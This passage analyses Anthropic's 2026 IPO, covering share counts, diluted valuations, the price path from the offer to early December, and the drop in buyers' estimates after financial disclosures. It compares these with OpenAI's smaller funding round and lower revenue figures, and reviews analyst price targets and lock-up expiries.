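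After its IPO, Anthropic had about 13.2 billion outstanding shares, according to Freedom Bunker's blog post *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). Employees had options to buy another 1.77 billion and were due to receive 1.07 billion more if they stayed. Anthropic had also reserved 2.05 billion for future grants. At $83 a share, the outstanding shares were worth $1.1 trillion and the fully diluted total was $1.5 trillion. Without the reserved shares, which Anthropic had not yet promised to anyone, the diluted total would be about $1.33 trillion.

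Comparing a funding-round valuation with the value of outstanding shares is misleading. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) sets the $965 billion valuation from May beside $1.02 trillion, the value of outstanding shares at $78 each, which looks like a rise of 6%. But at $58.90 a share, the May valuation implies 16.4 billion shares, while the $1.02 trillion figure covers only about 13 billion. The May valuation therefore included many shares that did not yet exist. The share price would have risen by 32%.

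### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

The Paypers reports that in early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* dates that figure to mid-August. After Anthropic briefed investors on its finances later in October, their estimates fell to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the price range Anthropic chose soon afterwards valued the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion on a fully diluted basis, so the investors' estimates were probably fully diluted too.

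Buyers had learned that growth was slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but a buyer who had expected the earlier rate to continue would have had to cut their estimate sharply. Anthropic also disclosed that more than 80% of its latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so a better model from a rival could quickly hurt its sales.

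An amended filing in early November added Anthropic's third-quarter results, which showed an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had spent $5 billion on short-term computing. That purchase was much larger than the loss, but Anthropic might have sold less without it.

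The filing also contained good news. Annualized revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. That 14% increase was about the same as the monthly pace in the third quarter, so growth had at least stopped slowing.

People can still misread figures that are checkable. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from the rising value of notes that investors could exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion through such a note and the shares the lender can claim become worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss, even though it has paid nothing and the loss comes from the rise in its share value. Business Today attributed Anthropic's first-half loss of $80 billion largely to the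 cost of computing, which was only about $9 billion. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in that half.

The Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies fell 6.4% on November 5, after the Democrats won the midterm elections and investors feared new obstacles to building data centres. Buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value dropped to $1.2–1.3 trillion, and some investors considered $1.1 trillion. One existing shareholder had suggested aiming for about $1 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

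On November 10, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Investors ordered about six times the number of shares on offer, and on November 18 Anthropic raised the price to $83 and the number of shares to 980 million. The banks also used their right to buy another 147 million. The public offering totaled $93.5 billion, and seven suppliers and business partners bought a further $26 billion of shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026).

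The shares rose on their first day but fell below the offer price within a week. They reached a record high on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and rose again the next day, according to the German investor site's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The values below use Freedom Bunker's share counts and include the banks' extra shares from the start of trading.

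| Date | Share price | Value of outstanding shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 10, proposed range | $70 to $78 | $0.9 to $1.0 trillion | $1.3 to $1.4 trillion |
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| November 25, lowest point | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
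| November 30, close | $106.45 | $1.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| December 4, close | $126.00 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

Anthropic's share price rose 16% on November 30, the day investors learned that Amodei was delaying the training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and alignment. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, investors took the delay as a sign of strength. But AI shares in general were recovering, and MSCI was adding Anthropic to its main stock indexes. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward caution, though the delay clearly didn't frighten them.

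### OpenAI's smaller round

In September, OpenAI sought to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion while still seeking about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. It then cut its target to at most $20 billion. By November 6, investors had paid in about $11 billion, Hindustan Times reports.

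OpenAI's funding round had no final size by December 4. CNBC reported on November 12 that the company had raised $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. But on December 1 the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion and said that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. The $15 billion may have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

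Investors in OpenAI had no prospectus, but they too received disappointing figures. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier. The news became public on October 8, and AI shares fell. The gap may partly reflect a change in definition, since Deutscher describes the $50 billion as a net figure.

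Investors also worried about how fast OpenAI was spending. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, more than Anthropic's total operating losses to date. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that critics doubted OpenAI's annualized figures, and that some backers disliked hearing the lower valuation presented as a benefit. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest.

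OpenAI answered that its annualized revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter. It forecast revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027. The 2026 forecast looks safe, since OpenAI had revenue of $12.4 billion in the first half and about $10 billion in the third quarter, and would have another $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter if sales stayed at $50 billion a year. Meeting the 2027 forecast would require revenue to triple in a year.

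A shorter-term forecast by OpenAI soon looked too optimistic. The Paypers reported that OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November it was still $50 billion, about 20% below an internal target for the quarter, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. It would have to grow 40% in December to reach $70 billion.

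That forecast is an exception to the good record of OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier sales forecasts, and OpenAI made it while selling shares. The internal target works out at about $62 billion, less than the figure investors heard, so OpenAI may have exaggerated. But the two numbers may refer to different dates within the quarter, and OpenAI's managers may have sincerely expected a strong December.

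OpenAI still sought a higher valuation relative to sales than Anthropic, although it disclosed less and was growing more slowly. Its $1.25 trillion valuation was 25 times its annualized revenue, while Anthropic's fully diluted value at its offer price was about 18.5 times. However, OpenAI had found investors for only about $11 billion at its valuation, while Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in its listing.

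### Whether new information moved the prices

The fall in October looks like a correction of private optimism. Using the midpoint of each range, estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about $550 billion after the briefing on its finances and by about $200 billion after the market fell on November 5. Nearly three quarters of the total fall therefore came after the briefing.

That comparison overstates the effect of disclosure, because $2 trillion was buyers' highest estimate and the later ranges reflect more typical estimates. AI shares also fell during October. thezvi reports that the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by only about 4% on the third-quarter results, because traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

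Investors in private rounds also knew more than the public did. Those who bought in May could ask to see Anthropic's accounts, so the prospectus contained less that was new to them. Even at the lowest price on the worst day of trading, their shares were worth 25% more than they had paid. No funding round is known to have valued the company at $2 trillion, so if disclosure corrected anything in October, it was hopes about what the next buyers would pay.

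The wider market's fall explains much of what happened in November. After the market fell on November 5, the middle of buyers' estimates for Anthropic dropped about 14%, roughly twice as much as the index. Shares in young companies often move more than the market, so this drop could have happened without any news about Anthropic. OpenAI had already lowered its valuation by 11% in October, during a bad week for technology shares.

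But the two companies did not always move together. After news broke that OpenAI had missed its target, shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell by as much as 10% on December 4. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft also fell, while Anthropic rose 4% to a record close. Investors evidently treated the report as bad news for OpenAI and its suppliers, and perhaps as good news for its main rival.

By December, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about $2.3 trillion, more than buyers' highest estimates in early October, although it had published no newer quarterly accounts. It had released a new model and published striking research on cryptography, but neither could have changed its past results. The claim that disclosure exposed the $2 trillion estimate as overoptimistic therefore does not explain why investors paid more two months later, although the December price may have been too high.

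### Demand that did not depend on the price

Anthropic's listing attracted strong demand, but less than the orders suggest. Investors who expect to receive only part of what they request have a reason to ask for more than they want. Someone who wants 100 shares and expects to get a sixth of their order will order 600. Hindustan Times reported that BlackRock received about half of the roughly $10 billion of shares it asked for, and that one small investor who asked for 200 shares got four.

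The first-day rise is better evidence of demand, because people were paying for shares they received. At the closing price, the shares in the public offering were worth $16 billion more than their buyers had paid. Freedom Bunker describes a rise of about 20% after a listing as customary, so Anthropic's 17% rise was ordinary. People who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the end of the day.

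Some buyers would have bought at almost any price. The suppliers and partners had agreed to invest $26 billion, about 22% of all the money raised. When the share price rose from the originally planned $74 to $83, they accepted 313 million shares instead of 351 million for the same money. Several of them also profit when Anthropic buys chips or computing.

Index funds also buy with little regard to price. They hold the companies in an index, usually in proportion to the value of the shares available to the public, and have to buy a company's shares when the index adds it. Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, estimated that such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Traders who know this can buy first and sell to the funds later.

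In the earlier example of ten investors who disagreed, the developer could sell $3 billion of shares to the top three at a valuation of $24 billion. If an index fund takes $1 billion of the shares at any price, the developer has to persuade only the top two, and the valuation rises to $26 billion even though nobody has become more optimistic.

Anthropic also sold only 1.127 billion shares in the public offering, about 8% of those outstanding, so a fairly small group of buyers set the value of the whole company. Short sellers have few shares to borrow when most owners cannot yet lend or sell theirs. The shares still fell below $83 on November 24, but short selling may not have contributed, since early buyers and some employees were free to sell.

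The supply of shares will grow in steps. Holders could sell up to 299 million more from December 15, up to 1.7 billion after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, and up to 3 billion by mid-May 2027. If the December price depends heavily on scarcity, it should fall as those dates approach. But investors already know the dates, so the price should reflect some of the added supply before anyone sells.

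### What analysts expected

Twelve analysts rated Anthropic's shares a "buy" and one a "hold", according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. Their price targets ranged from $135 at Wolfe Research to $300 at Arete Research. Baird was more cautious and set a target of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. The share price passed Baird's target within a week.

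None of these firms helped run the listing, so they had not earned fees from a sale they then had to defend. But their targets differ too much to confirm any particular value. At $125 each, the outstanding shares would be worth about $1.7 trillion, and at $300 about $4 trillion. All the analysts had the same prospectus, so the gap must come mostly from different beliefs about the future.

The research firm New Constructs called the listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility", according to Yeni Şafak. Freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, and the price of processing text with AI had fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic could lose its profits if customers come to see the models as interchangeable, even if AI becomes as useful as the company's founders expect. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, replied that if use kept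 growing at the same rate, total spending on AI would not shrink even after a 90% price cut.

Gary Marcus thought Anthropic had no chance of meeting its financial projections, while thezvi considered them modest in many ways and offered to bet on them. Lenders were somewhere in between. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its riskier debt paid about 8.5% a year. Lenders receive at most the agreed interest and repayment, however well Anthropic does, so they mainly consider the chance of default. Shareholders can accept the same chance of default and still pay a high price because they would get most of the gains if the company succeeded.
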